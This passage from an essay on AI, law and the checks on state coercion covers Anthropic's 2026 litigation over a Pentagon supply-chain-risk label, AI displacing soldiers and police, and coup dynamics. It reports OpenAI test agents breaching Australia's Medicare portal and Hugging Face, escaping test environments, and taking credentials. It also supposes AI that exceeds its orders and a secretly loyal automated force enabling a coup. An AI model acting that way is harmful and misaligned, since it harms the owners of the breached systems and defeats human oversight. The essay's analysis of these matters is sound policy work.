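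She also found that the government had penalised Anthropic without giving it a chance to respond, and that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott the company. The government had changed its reasons. In a statement of 17 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. After the company showed that it could not access a model once the department had installed it, the government instead cited the risk that Anthropic would tamper with a future version.

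Although Anthropic won in part, Lin rejected its claim that the president had violated the separation of powers and ruled for five agencies that had taken only provisional steps. Thayer objects that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier's veto creates for commanders.

Shared expectation could explain the department's five months of obedience, but self-interest could explain it about as well. The injunction left the department free to stop using Claude, so it gave up little by obeying. The department also had another designation, which Lin's order did not affect.

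### Another court and another statute

Anthropic had to challenge that designation directly in the D.C. Circuit, before Katsas, Rao and Karen LeCraft Henderson. On 8 April the three judges refused to suspend it while they considered the case, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that they weighed a contained financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the Department of War obtains vital AI during a war. At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that Anthropic's model might not work as the government wanted, and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

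On 25 September the court ruled 2–1 for the department. Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for its decision, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority had no reason to doubt that Anthropic meant well and did not dispute Lin's conclusions about the other statute, but it read the statute in this case as covering a supplier's conduct regardless of motive.

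| | The law Lin considered | The law the D.C. Circuit considered |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Does the supplier need a hostile motive? | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
| Did the designation punish speech? | Yes | No, by the same majority |
| Result | Lin struck the designation down on 27 August | The court upheld the designation on 25 September |
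| Effect | The department cannot rely on it | The department can remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department |

The different statutes explain much but not all of the split. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation. Lin discussed what appear to be the same episodes but gave them less weight. The researchers, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial Claude rather than the government version, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. In the other episode, an executive questioned how the military was using Claude, and Amodei later told the department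 that the company had no objection.

The courts also differed in how much they deferred to the department. The D.C. Circuit asked whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable and resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour, because the case involved national security. Lin agreed that the government deserves deference on such matters but held that it could not use them as a pretext for punishing a critic. Henderson, the dissenting judge, thought that the 2018 law required malicious intent too.

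Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to reconsider. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, it argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor. It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice the statute requires. The majority had excused this, reasoning that hearing from Anthropic would not have changed his decision. That is an odd reason, since an official can usually say he had already made up his mind.

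The government opposed the request for rehearing on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). No decision had been reported by 4 December. Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. But the court had just declined to revisit a ruling that let the administration expand fast-track deportations (Lotshaw 2026, *DC Circ. Won't Rehear Expedited Removal Case*).

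### What "still" meant

Between the two rulings, an official seemed to announce that the Pentagon was ignoring Lin. On 2 September the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the administration now trusted Anthropic and described the company as "back on the right side" (Axios' *Lutnick*, 2026). The next day Michael posted that Anthropic "is still a designated Supply Chain Risk" at the department and "for the Defense Industrial Base", meaning the companies that supply the military. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* presented his post as contradicting the judge.

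The first half of the post was true. Lin had struck down one designation a week earlier. The designation under the 2018 law was never before her, and the D.C. Circuit had declined to suspend it in April. Legal experts told FedScoop that Michael was probably referring to the designation under the 2018 law (*Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues*). His spokespeople would not clarify.

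The words about the industrial base are harder to judge. If Michael meant that contractors could not use Claude in their work for the department, the 2018 law supported him. If he meant that Hegseth's ban on all dealings with Anthropic still applied, he was wrong, because Lin had blocked it. Hegseth's directive of 27 February had also ordered the designation, and Lin had barred the government from carrying out that directive. Simona Grossi, a law professor who had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, told FedScoop it was therefore not obvious that officials could keep using any designation that came from it. The D.C. Circuit's later ruling supports the government on this point, though Anthropic is still contesting it.

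On the available evidence, Michael relied on the other designation and did not defy Lin. The government acted as if it meant to win in court, filing its disagreement with her reasoning in the D.C. Circuit on the day of his post. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) recounts that when Michael was asked on television on 20 November whether Anthropic was still a risk, he answered that a federal appeals court had confirmed it. His answer can't prove what he had in mind in September, before that court had ruled, but it is consistent with his having relied on the other designation. The reports of his post also describe no step that would have broken the injunction, such as a new order to contractors.

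Even a true statement can weaken a judgment if it leaves people unsure whether the judgment holds. Much of Lin's ruling took effect through people she did not need to command. A contractor could now use Claude in its civilian business without fear of Hegseth's ban, but only if it believed the ban was gone. Grossi thought the government's mixed messages might make companies avoid Anthropic for fear of becoming the next target. A muddled ruling caused the same problem for Ben, the baker.

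### What the five views can take from the case

The agencies' behaviour is discouraging for people who think that rights depend on many willing helpers. Thousands of officials worked there, yet the agencies cut Anthropic off within hours of a social media post telling them to. A judge later found that carrying out the instruction was unlawful. The refusal that mattered came from Anthropic, a supplier whose help the department wanted, when it said no to two uses of its AI.

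Because the department could turn to other suppliers, that refusal did not show that one company can stop a government. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal at about the time of the penalties. Concentration would make a refusal harder to get around. Suppose each leading developer has an even chance of refusing some demand, independently of the others. A government that can turn to five developers will be refused by all of them only about 3% of the time, but one that depends on a single developer will be refused half the time. A sole developer could therefore protect the public better than five could, or extract concessions from the government. The government would also have much more reason to seize control of it, and the Defense Production Act threat suggests how that might begin.

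The dispute gives more support to the view that law is a coordination equilibrium. Trump and Hegseth had called the company's conduct a danger to American lives, but the government obeyed a single district judge without marshals enforcing her order. Anthropic kept arguing in a court that had ruled against it. But neither side had to give up much. Judge Lin was careful not to order the government to keep using Claude in a war or to stop using it in the middle of one, which would have properly tested the expectation that courts will be obeyed.

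Defenders of a strong central enforcer can cite the D.C. Circuit's ruling, which leaves the choice of military suppliers with officials who answer to an elected president. Lin's findings are harder for them to explain, because she agreed that the department could choose its suppliers but found that the same officials had used the government's buying power to punish a critic. The appeals court disagreed about the motive, so the case doesn't settle whether this was ordinary purchasing or retaliation. It does show how much damage a government can threaten without using force, since Hegseth needed only to tell every defence contractor to choose between the government and its critic.

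The case may matter most to supporters of law-following AI, although nobody in it proposed such a system. The department said it wanted Claude only for lawful uses, so a system that refused only unlawful orders might have satisfied both sides in theory. But the D.C. Circuit let the department treat a supplier as a risk because its model might not perform tasks that the department considers authorised and necessary. A model that refused an order as unlawful would raise the same worry whenever the department's lawyers thought the order was lawful. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation*, the ruling may let agencies use the 2018 law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do.

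A statute requiring military AI to refuse unlawful orders would give suppliers a much better defence than a company's own written rules. The dispute was about contract terms, and no court heard evidence of Claude declining an unlawful military order, so it can't be used to judge whether such refusals would work.

Advocates of wide access can point out that having several good suppliers kept the department and Anthropic from dictating to each other. The department could replace Claude, at least in time, and Anthropic could survive without the department. But the same competition made Anthropic's two limits easy to get around, and a good enough open-weight model would have made that even easier.

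The case is also weak evidence of whether ordinary people can make a government obey. Anthropic could afford to fight in two courts at once, and 15 outside groups of supporters and experts filed briefs in its D.C. case. Parts of the government kept using its models. On 19 November it sold shares to the public at a value of almost $2 trillion, while the Pentagon was still calling it a risk. The detainees in New Jersey had the same right to government obedience to a judge's order, but officials broke more than 50 such orders in ten weeks.

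## Whether AI can replace the people coercion relies on

People had to arrest the New Jersey detainees, take them to a detention centre and guard them. Any of those people could have objected when the government broke a court order. If AI did all of those jobs, there might be nobody to object. But coercion takes many kinds of work, and AI is much better at some than others.

### Seven jobs in a restless city

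A government that wants to control a city during protests needs staff to watch the streets, select targets, decide what to do about them, pay everyone involved, make arrests, hold places such as bridges and squares, and keep the equipment working.

The table uses invented staffing figures. Without AI, the government has 50 officers patrolling at any time. It also has ten arrest teams of five, who work one shift a day, and 20 checkpoints with four guards each. A post staffed around the clock takes 4.2 people, because a week has 168 hours and each person works 40.

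| Job | What AI does now | What people still do | Staff without AI | Staff with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching | Matches faces on camera to records | Check the matches | 210 | 42 |
| Selecting targets | Searches files and suggests names | Check the names and follow up tips | 40 | 10 |
| Deciding | Drafts assessments and scores risks | Approve the order and answer for it | 10 | 10 |
| Paying | Processes routine payments and flags odd ones | Set budgets and correct errors | 10 | 2 |
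| Arresting | Helps confirm who someone is | Catch, restrain and transport the person | 70 | 70 |
| Holding ground | Watches from drones and cameras | Search people and turn back crowds | 336 | 336 |
| Maintaining equipment | Predicts which parts will fail | Fit the parts and lay the cables | 30 | 40 |
| Total | | | 706 | 510 |

With AI, 54 people can do the watching, selecting and paying that would otherwise take 260. The whole operation shrinks by only 28%, because most of the staff make arrests or guard checkpoints. If each person independently has a 0.1% chance of refusing or reporting an unlawful order, the chance that at least one does so falls from 51% to 40%. If machines also made the arrests and guarded the checkpoints, 104 people would remain and the chance would be about 10%. Robots that could work in a crowded street would reduce the chance of a refusal or report more than better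 software for desk jobs would.

Armed aerial drones might be able to clear a square without any guards. But a government usually wants to run the city afterwards, which involves tasks these drones can't do, such as searching a car or taking a prisoner to a cell.

The calculation also wrongly treats everyone as equally important. A guard who walks away leaves a gap at one checkpoint, but a few technicians could switch off every camera in the city, so AI would give some of the remaining staff more power to stop the government. A ruler could respond by vetting 40 technicians carefully and paying them very well, much as Myerson's ruler looked after his 30 captains.

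### When soldiers stop obeying

In the Philippines in 2001, army commanders announced they would no longer follow President Joseph Estrada's orders, and he lost office amid protests. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* counts this as a new kind of coup because the army did not formally intervene.

To find out how much such defections matter, Stephan and Chenoweth (2008), in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence. They counted a campaign as a success if it had a visible effect and reached its goal within two years of ending. They counted a defection only if security forces stopped carrying out orders on a large scale, so a single desertion did not qualify.

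Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Defections occurred in about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that in the rest, civil servants or other civilians may have withdrawn their support instead, as in many of the 1989 revolutions in Europe.

Among campaigns that the government met with violence, defections multiplied the odds of success over failure by 4.4. Among nonviolent campaigns alone, they multiplied the odds by about 46. If we ignore partial successes, a campaign with a 20% chance of success has odds of one to four. Multiplying those odds by 4.4 raises its chance to 53%, and multiplying them by 46 raises it to 92%. The estimate of 46 is less reliable because it comes from only 94 campaigns.

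The main problem with both figures is that soldiers may defect because they see that the protesters are winning. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that their data can't establish which came first, and that the data leave out campaigns that governments crushed at the start, when the security forces presumably obeyed.

Other researchers have since challenged the study's best-known claim, that nonviolence works better than violence. Dworschak (2023), in *Replicating and assessing evidence on nonviolent effectiveness*, found that this result was highly sensitive to missing campaigns and to factors the analysis left out. Crabtree and Holbein (2026) report that Chenoweth and Stephan's later book of the same title misstated some results in favour of civil resistance, and that others did not hold up under modest changes to the statistical model. The refusal check depends only on governments struggling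 when their forces stop obeying, not on nonviolence working better than violence. But the figures on defection come from the same line of research, so they deserve some of the same caution.

The book also offers personal ties to protesters as a reason why soldiers defect. According to Levine's notes on the book, *Why Civil Resistance Works*, 60% of the larger nonviolent campaigns produced defections, and a movement with many kinds of members is more likely to include people who know someone in the security forces. A soldier may hesitate to fire on a crowd that includes his cousin, and this part of the check would disappear completely if machines replaced soldiers.

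Soldiers from far away may also lack such ties. In 1991, Indonesian troops in occupied East Timor fired on a funeral procession and killed more than 200 people. According to Stephan and Chenoweth, the East Timorese then worked with Indonesian opponents of the dictatorship and lobbied the foreign governments that supported it. In 1992, the US Congress cut off money for training Indonesia's military. East Timor became independent in 2002. Even a government whose troops obey may therefore depend on outsiders. An army of machines would increase that dependence, since few countries can make their own advanced chips.

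Nonviolent campaigns have succeeded less often since 2001, according to *Updating Nonviolent Campaigns*, which describes a later version of the data. Better surveillance may be part of the reason, but the decline began long before today's AI systems existed.

### Coups and what soldiers expect of each other

Soldiers face a similar choice when some of their officers try to seize power. In the 1970s there were about a dozen coup attempts a year, and roughly half succeeded, according to the Institute for Advanced Study. To explain why some succeed and others fail, Singh, in *Seizing Power*, assembled data on 471 attempts from 1950 to 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He studied Ghana most closely, examining seven attempts there between 1967 and 1981.

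Singh argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which each soldier wants to do what the other soldiers will do, because few want to fight their own comrades and backing the loser can be fatal. This makes a coup different from a battle, which the stronger side wins, and from an election, which the more popular side wins.

An officer who would rather the government survived might still join a coup if he thinks it is likely to succeed. Suppose, using invented payoffs, that he gains 10 if he ends up on the winning side, loses 10 if he ends up on the losing side, and gains 3 from standing by the government, whoever wins. If he thinks the coup will succeed with probability *p*, joining it is worth 20*p* − 10 to him and staying loyal is worth 13 − 20*p*, so he joins if *p* is above 57.5%.

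This is why coup plotters rush to capture the radio station. According to a review of Singh's book in War on the Rocks, they should use the broadcast to announce that they have already won and that everyone important supports them, rather than to air their grievances, because soldiers who believe the announcement will go along with the coup and so make it succeed. Generals find this easier than junior officers do because they have more influence and better connections.

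Controlling the broadcasts does not always make a coup succeed. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, by the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz, points out that the plotters in Turkey in 2016 took over the state broadcaster and CNN Turk and still failed. She also questions Singh's use of a 1967 attempt in Ghana, which collapsed when loyal mid-level officers arrested the plotters. Her most important criticism is that soldiers may find an announcement convincing only if they already think the government has lost its right to rule. If so, their expectations depend partly on their views of legitimacy, as the theory of law as a coordination equilibrium would predict.

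A machine that obeyed one commander would behave the same way whether that commander's chance of winning was 5% or 95%. Human officers who saw it in the streets would raise their estimates of that chance, so changing the outcome would take fewer machines than defeating the whole army. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson suggests that a secretly loyal tenth of an automated force could be enough if the rest were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. This is a serious problem for the idea that military AI should stay out of such a crisis.

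### Facial recognition and protest in China

Governments already use AI to watch people, and it seems to help them prevent unrest. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined reports of protests and other unrest across China with records of local police purchases. They found that police bought more facial-recognition AI in the three months after unrest than they otherwise would have.

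They used the weather to measure the effect of this AI. A simple comparison of places with and without it would not have worked, because police buy it where they expect trouble. Some weather makes unrest more likely, partly because it makes gathering easier. If two cities have equally favourable weather for protest but unrest rises less in the city whose police have more AI, the AI may be the reason.

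A large increase in police AI (one standard deviation) reduced the number of extra incidents that good protest weather brought to a city by about a quarter. When police had also bought more high-resolution cameras, the number fell by about half. Cameras without AI made no detectable difference, nor did AI that other parts of local government had bought. That makes it less likely that the police AI was just a sign of a well-run city.

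The weather was random, but police forces' AI purchases were not, so forces that bought more AI may also have changed their tactics in ways Beraja and colleagues could not see. Their simplest estimate was only marginally significant, although it became stronger when they allowed for differences in population. They also relied on reports of unrest, which censors can suppress, but they found similar results for protests, public demands and threats, which censors may treat differently. They do not claim that China's political stability comes mainly from AI.

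Their figures on police hiring are especially relevant to the refusal check. A year after buying the technology, police forces were hiring fewer people, and a larger share of recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. The researchers had expected this, because cameras can replace officers who walk the streets, but someone still has to examine what the software finds. A patrol officer who sees a neighbour at a protest can decide not to report her. An analyst who receives her name from a computer is less likely to know her, and the computer may keep a record if he ignores it. The study did not measure refusals, so the idea that analysts would refuse less often is a guess.

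The study covers facial recognition from before chatbots were in wide use. More recent US figures measure how widely the government uses AI, but not whether it has made anyone less willing to protest.

### What American agencies report

US federal agencies have to publish lists of how they use AI. The combined list for 2025 has 3,611 entries, 105% more than in 2024, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports a smaller increase, evidently because it uses a higher total for 2024. Some of the growth came only from changes in reporting. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425, mostly because it listed research projects it had previously left out.

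Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* counts 170 AI uses that support law enforcement at the Department of Justice and 86 at the Department of Homeland Security, together about 7% of the federal AI uses listed. The true number of law enforcement uses is probably higher, because other agencies also enforce laws and many entries have no category. The list leaves out the Department of Defense and parts of the intelligence community, which may have the uses that matter most for a coup.

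Not all of these systems are running. According to MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025*, 188 of the Justice Department's 315 entries were active, and about 62% of its deployed uses were for law enforcement. That would be roughly 117 systems. At Homeland Security, the border agency reported 49 law-enforcement uses and ICE reported 29, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).

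The descriptions fit the first rows of the table better than the later ones. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Homeland Security has facial-recognition tools and a system that helps identify people to deport. Agents from ICE and the border agency also have an app called Mobile Fortify, which compares a person's face or fingerprints with government records, according to FedScoop. The app helps agents identify the people they stop, but the agents still make the arrests.

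It is harder to tell how far AI has moved into making decisions. Agencies must label a use "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. They gave 445 uses that label, including 114 at Justice and 55 at Homeland Security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. Nearly half were at the Department of Veterans Affairs, so the label covers much more than coercion. It may also miss some coercive uses, because agencies excused another 110 uses that would normally have qualified, often by arguing that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that she found this test extremely narrow. If an officer approves 200 names a day from a software-ranked list, the agency can say that he makes the decisions, even though he has only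 about two minutes for each.

A few entries support Rozenshtein's concern that AI could help a president control the bureaucracy. An agency that funds services for children and families uses two tools to find job descriptions and grants that conflict with the president's orders against diversity programmes. Eric Ueland, a senior White House budget official, has suggested using AI to check that agencies' work is consistent with "presidential direction and presidential intent".

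### AI that exceeds its orders

A ruler who wants to replace soldiers with AI needs systems that do what he orders and nothing else. Developers cannot yet guarantee this. Kolt points out that AI agents often take shortcuts that meet a target without doing what their designers wanted. For example, a system told to empty a square as fast as possible might drive vehicles into the crowd when its commander only wanted people to go home.

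A soldier who refuses to fire protects the people in front of him, but an AI system that exceeds its orders may hurt people its commander never meant to target. Unreliable AI protects citizens only indirectly, by making rulers reluctant to depend on it.

How reluctant governments are to rely on AI should depend on the job. Suppose a system oversteps its instructions once in every 1,000 tasks and a government gives it 10,000 tasks a day. It would overstep about ten times a day. If the system handles payments, a clerk can reverse most of the damage, but if it controls armed vehicles near the presidential palace, one mistake could kill the president.

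Facial recognition can be useful to a government even if it makes many mistakes. Suppose cameras scan a million people a day, 100 of whom are wanted. If the software recognises 99% of the wanted people and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, it produces about 99 correct matches and 1,000 false ones, so only about 9% of the people it flags are wanted. A government that cared about innocent people would need staff to check every match, but one that mainly wanted to frighten people away from protests might not bother.

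Human forces are unreliable too, in a way that may worry a ruler more than machine errors would. Soldiers usually obey, but when they stop, many of them may stop at once, during the crisis in which he needs them most. A ruler who fears this might prefer machines that make scattered mistakes all year, even if a careful company would consider them too unreliable to sell.

The limit may also be temporary. Developers have strong reasons to make AI agents stay within their instructions, because businesses want this and so do people who worry about losing control of AI. If developers succeed, AI will become a better substitute for loyal soldiers, unless they also build it to refuse unlawful orders.

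### How to tell if the check is weakening

To measure whether AI is replacing the people coercion relies on, researchers could follow a sample of arrests, evictions and seizures from the first instruction to the last step. For each one, they could count the people who knew enough to object and could have stopped it or reported it to someone who would. If that number fell from 30 to three over several years, the check on coercion would depend on far fewer people, even if the agency still employed as many staff. Counting AI systems wouldn't show this change. NASA added more entries to the federal list of AI systems in a year than Justice and Homeland Security have for law enforcement, and few people would feel less free because of it.

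They would also need to know what happens after someone refuses. Suppose officials give 1,000 legally doubtful orders in a year, staff refuse 40 of them, and 30 of those never go ahead. Five years later, staff again refuse 40 out of 1,000, but software carries out 35 of those 40 anyway. The refusal rate is still 4%, but the share of doubtful orders stopped by a refusal has fallen from 3% to 0.5%. The share stopped is the best single measure of the check, because it shows whether refusing can still change the outcome.

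An agency is unlikely to keep an honest list of its doubtful orders, so an inspector or a court would have to compile one from complaints, messages and system logs. That list would still leave out orders that officials never gave because they expected a refusal. Inspectors could partly make up for this by running drills that send staff and AI systems the same fictitious unlawful order, much as companies test employees with fake scam emails. Inspectors would have to stop each drill before anyone acted on the order, and vary the orders enough that neither people nor AI systems could easily recognise a test.

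A mass protest would be a harsher test of whether AI can replace security forces. If they refused orders on a large scale and the government stayed in control because machines did their work, refusal would have failed as a check on the government in the situation where it has mattered most. Researchers should look for earlier signs, such as whether governments whose police have bought a lot of AI survive defections more often than similar governments without it.

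## Whether injured people can enforce rights against AI developers

Someone harmed by an AI agent may not know that an agent was involved, let alone which company was running it, whereas a protester arrested by the police knows who made the arrest.

Suppose an AI agent that a developer is testing gets into a police pound's records and deletes an instruction to hold a truck until its owner's case is over. The pound auctions the truck, and the owner blames the pound. To recover the truck's value from the developer, she would have to learn that someone had changed the record, trace the change to an agent and connect the agent to the developer. She would also have to prove that the developer was legally responsible, find a court with jurisdiction over it and win enough to cover the cost of the case. A chatbot could help her draft the claim, but she couldn't use it to find out what happened during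 the developer's test.

### The Medicare portal

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, OpenAI was researching medical spending with an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then opened non-public files on a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance.

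Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released at a senator's request. OpenAI's security staff had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of test and training runs. On 10 September they emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the office of the prime minister, Anthony Albanese. He announced the breach two weeks after the email.

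83 days passed between the breach and the email, and OpenAI knew about the breach for at least the last 29 of them. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met Australia's deputy prime minister in early September and didn't mention the breach. Kwon said Altman had not yet heard about it, although others at the company had (LBC's *OpenAI and Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*).

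OpenAI says its review found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* explains that the portal doesn't hold any, so this is easy to believe. If it had held them, a worried patient would have depended largely on OpenAI's logs to find out whether their records had been reached, because the government's own systems had missed the breach.

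### Hugging Face

Hugging Face is an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents being tested on their cyber skills broke into Hugging Face's systems and accessed some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face found the intrusion itself. It disclosed the attack on 16 July in a blog post that did not name OpenAI as the source, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later wrote that the agent's sophistication had made the company suspect a leading AI developer (DW).

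Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI learned about a week after the attack what its agents had done. OpenAI announced it on 21 July, and Altman thanked Hugging Face for its "partnership". Timnit Gebru, who runs an AI research institute in California, objected that Hugging Face had caught someone exploiting its systems and then found out who it was (Combs (2026), *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*).

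| | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | 19 June | 11–13 July |
| Who found it | OpenAI, by 12 August | Hugging Face, by 16 July |
| When the victim knew an OpenAI agent was responsible | 11 September, 84 days after the breach | By 21 July, 10 days after the attack began |
| When the public knew | 24 September | 16 July (the attack); 21 July (OpenAI's role) |
| Legal consequence | No police investigation as of November; plans for a new regulator and new offences | A lawsuit by an advocacy group |

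Hugging Face was unusually well placed to detect the attack because it works with AI models every day. Many agents working together are also easier to notice than one agent looking up statistics. Most victims are probably more like Services Australia, and many have no security team.

In another incident, neither the developer nor the victim told the public. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed only after a Reuters report that its agents had targeted a wiki. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, and said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

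OpenAI has responded faster since then. Kwon said the company now monitors models in real time during training, and that it told the state government of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). It has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Those organisations can look for damage and decide whether to bring a claim, but the notices don't help anyone whose case the company's review missed.

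### What the company knew

Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that autonomous AI is moving beyond the reach of law. An AI agent isn't a legal person, punishment doesn't motivate it, and Veitch thinks applying legal norms to its decisions is a category mistake. An injured person can't sue the agent but can sue the company that ran it. A California law passed in 2025 stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own, though they can still argue that they didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it.

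Many claims also depend on what people at the company knew. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, sued OpenAI in a California court on 29 September over the Hugging Face attack. LASST alleges that employees or officers caused the unauthorised access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", which means deliberately avoiding the truth (Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST points out that OpenAI switched off cyber safeguards and gave its agents tasks they couldn't solve as intended. OpenAI says the suit is without merit (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

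OpenAI's technical report could help both sides. If OpenAI didn't know about the attack until a week later, it's harder to argue that anyone at the company knowingly caused it. But OpenAI also acknowledged that it had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Missing a warning usually counts as carelessness rather than wilful blindness, so LASST will probably need internal messages showing that someone recognised the danger and chose not to look into it.

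Outsiders have not been able to check much of this. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis of the attack, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The warning signs from earlier weeks, which matter most to LASST's claim, fall outside those dates.

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents, but the claimant has to know enough to file one. Evidence can also be lost before she learns enough to sue. A company generally has to preserve records once it expects a lawsuit, but a victim who doesn't know what happened can't warn it that she may sue.

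Australian prosecutors would face a similar problem, because the country's main offence of unauthorised access to data requires that a person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. In September the deputy prime minister said the breach raised questions about whether OpenAI had broken the law. By November the federal police had received no formal report of a crime and opened no investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The victim was a national government with its own police force, so a small business is unlikely to get further by complaining.

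A government review has suggested a new offence of failing to prevent harm. A developer would commit it if its model did something harmful and the developer had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Prosecutors could then focus on the company's precautions instead of its employees' state of mind, though they would still need the company's records to show what those precautions were.

### Who can sue, and for what

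Hugging Face could sue for its own losses under California's computer-access law, but it has not joined LASST's suit, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. Delangue had written that he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. A company that hosts AI models may also have commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the firms that make them.

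LASST, which was not itself hacked, bases its right to sue on the staff time and money it spent responding to the incident. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023, provided the organisation spends the money on its existing mission and not just on the lawsuit. LASST is suing under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court issue an injunction or order a defendant to return money, but not award damages. The people whose computers the agents entered would therefore receive nothing even if LASST won completely.

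LASST wants an order forbidding OpenAI to knowingly access other people's computers without permission. Hacking is already illegal, so the order would mainly add the threat of contempt, and someone would still have to notice any new breach. Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, hopes the order would push the whole industry to change how it develops models.

People outside the United States face the further problem that most of the documents and witnesses are in California. Since June 2025, Australians have been able to sue for serious invasions of privacy, but only if the invasion was intentional or reckless. The European Union's revised product liability rules, which cover software that goes on the market after 9 December 2026, help more with evidence because a court can presume that a product was defective if the company refuses an order to disclose evidence. But the rules protect individuals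 rather than companies or agencies, and they don't cover an AI agent in an internal test because it isn't on the market.

### What regulators can find out for themselves

Regulators can demand information without first proving that anyone was harmed. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can require documents from developers of general-purpose models and run its own evaluations. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, though the money would not go to victims.

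The Commission still depends on developers to report serious incidents, such as deaths, major damage to property or violations of fundamental rights. An incident in which an agent read a few files of statistics might not qualify. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, although the Commission treats the duties on the riskiest models as applying throughout their development. Both breaches in the summer happened during internal tests, so whether the Act covers such tests may matter more than the size of the fine.

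An official at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The FTC can compel companies to produce documents and can seek orders that change what they do, but a 2021 Supreme Court ruling took away the main power it had used to win money for consumers.

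Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits of developers from 2028. An auditor might find an incident that a company had not disclosed, but only with access to the right logs. METR and Redwood were limited to one week in July, and an audit would have the same weakness if the developer could set its scope. The audits will also come too late to help anyone harmed in 2026 or 2027.

State attorneys general can go to court sooner because, unlike LASST, they usually don't have to show a loss of their own. On 28 September, Florida's attorney general asked a judge to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further.

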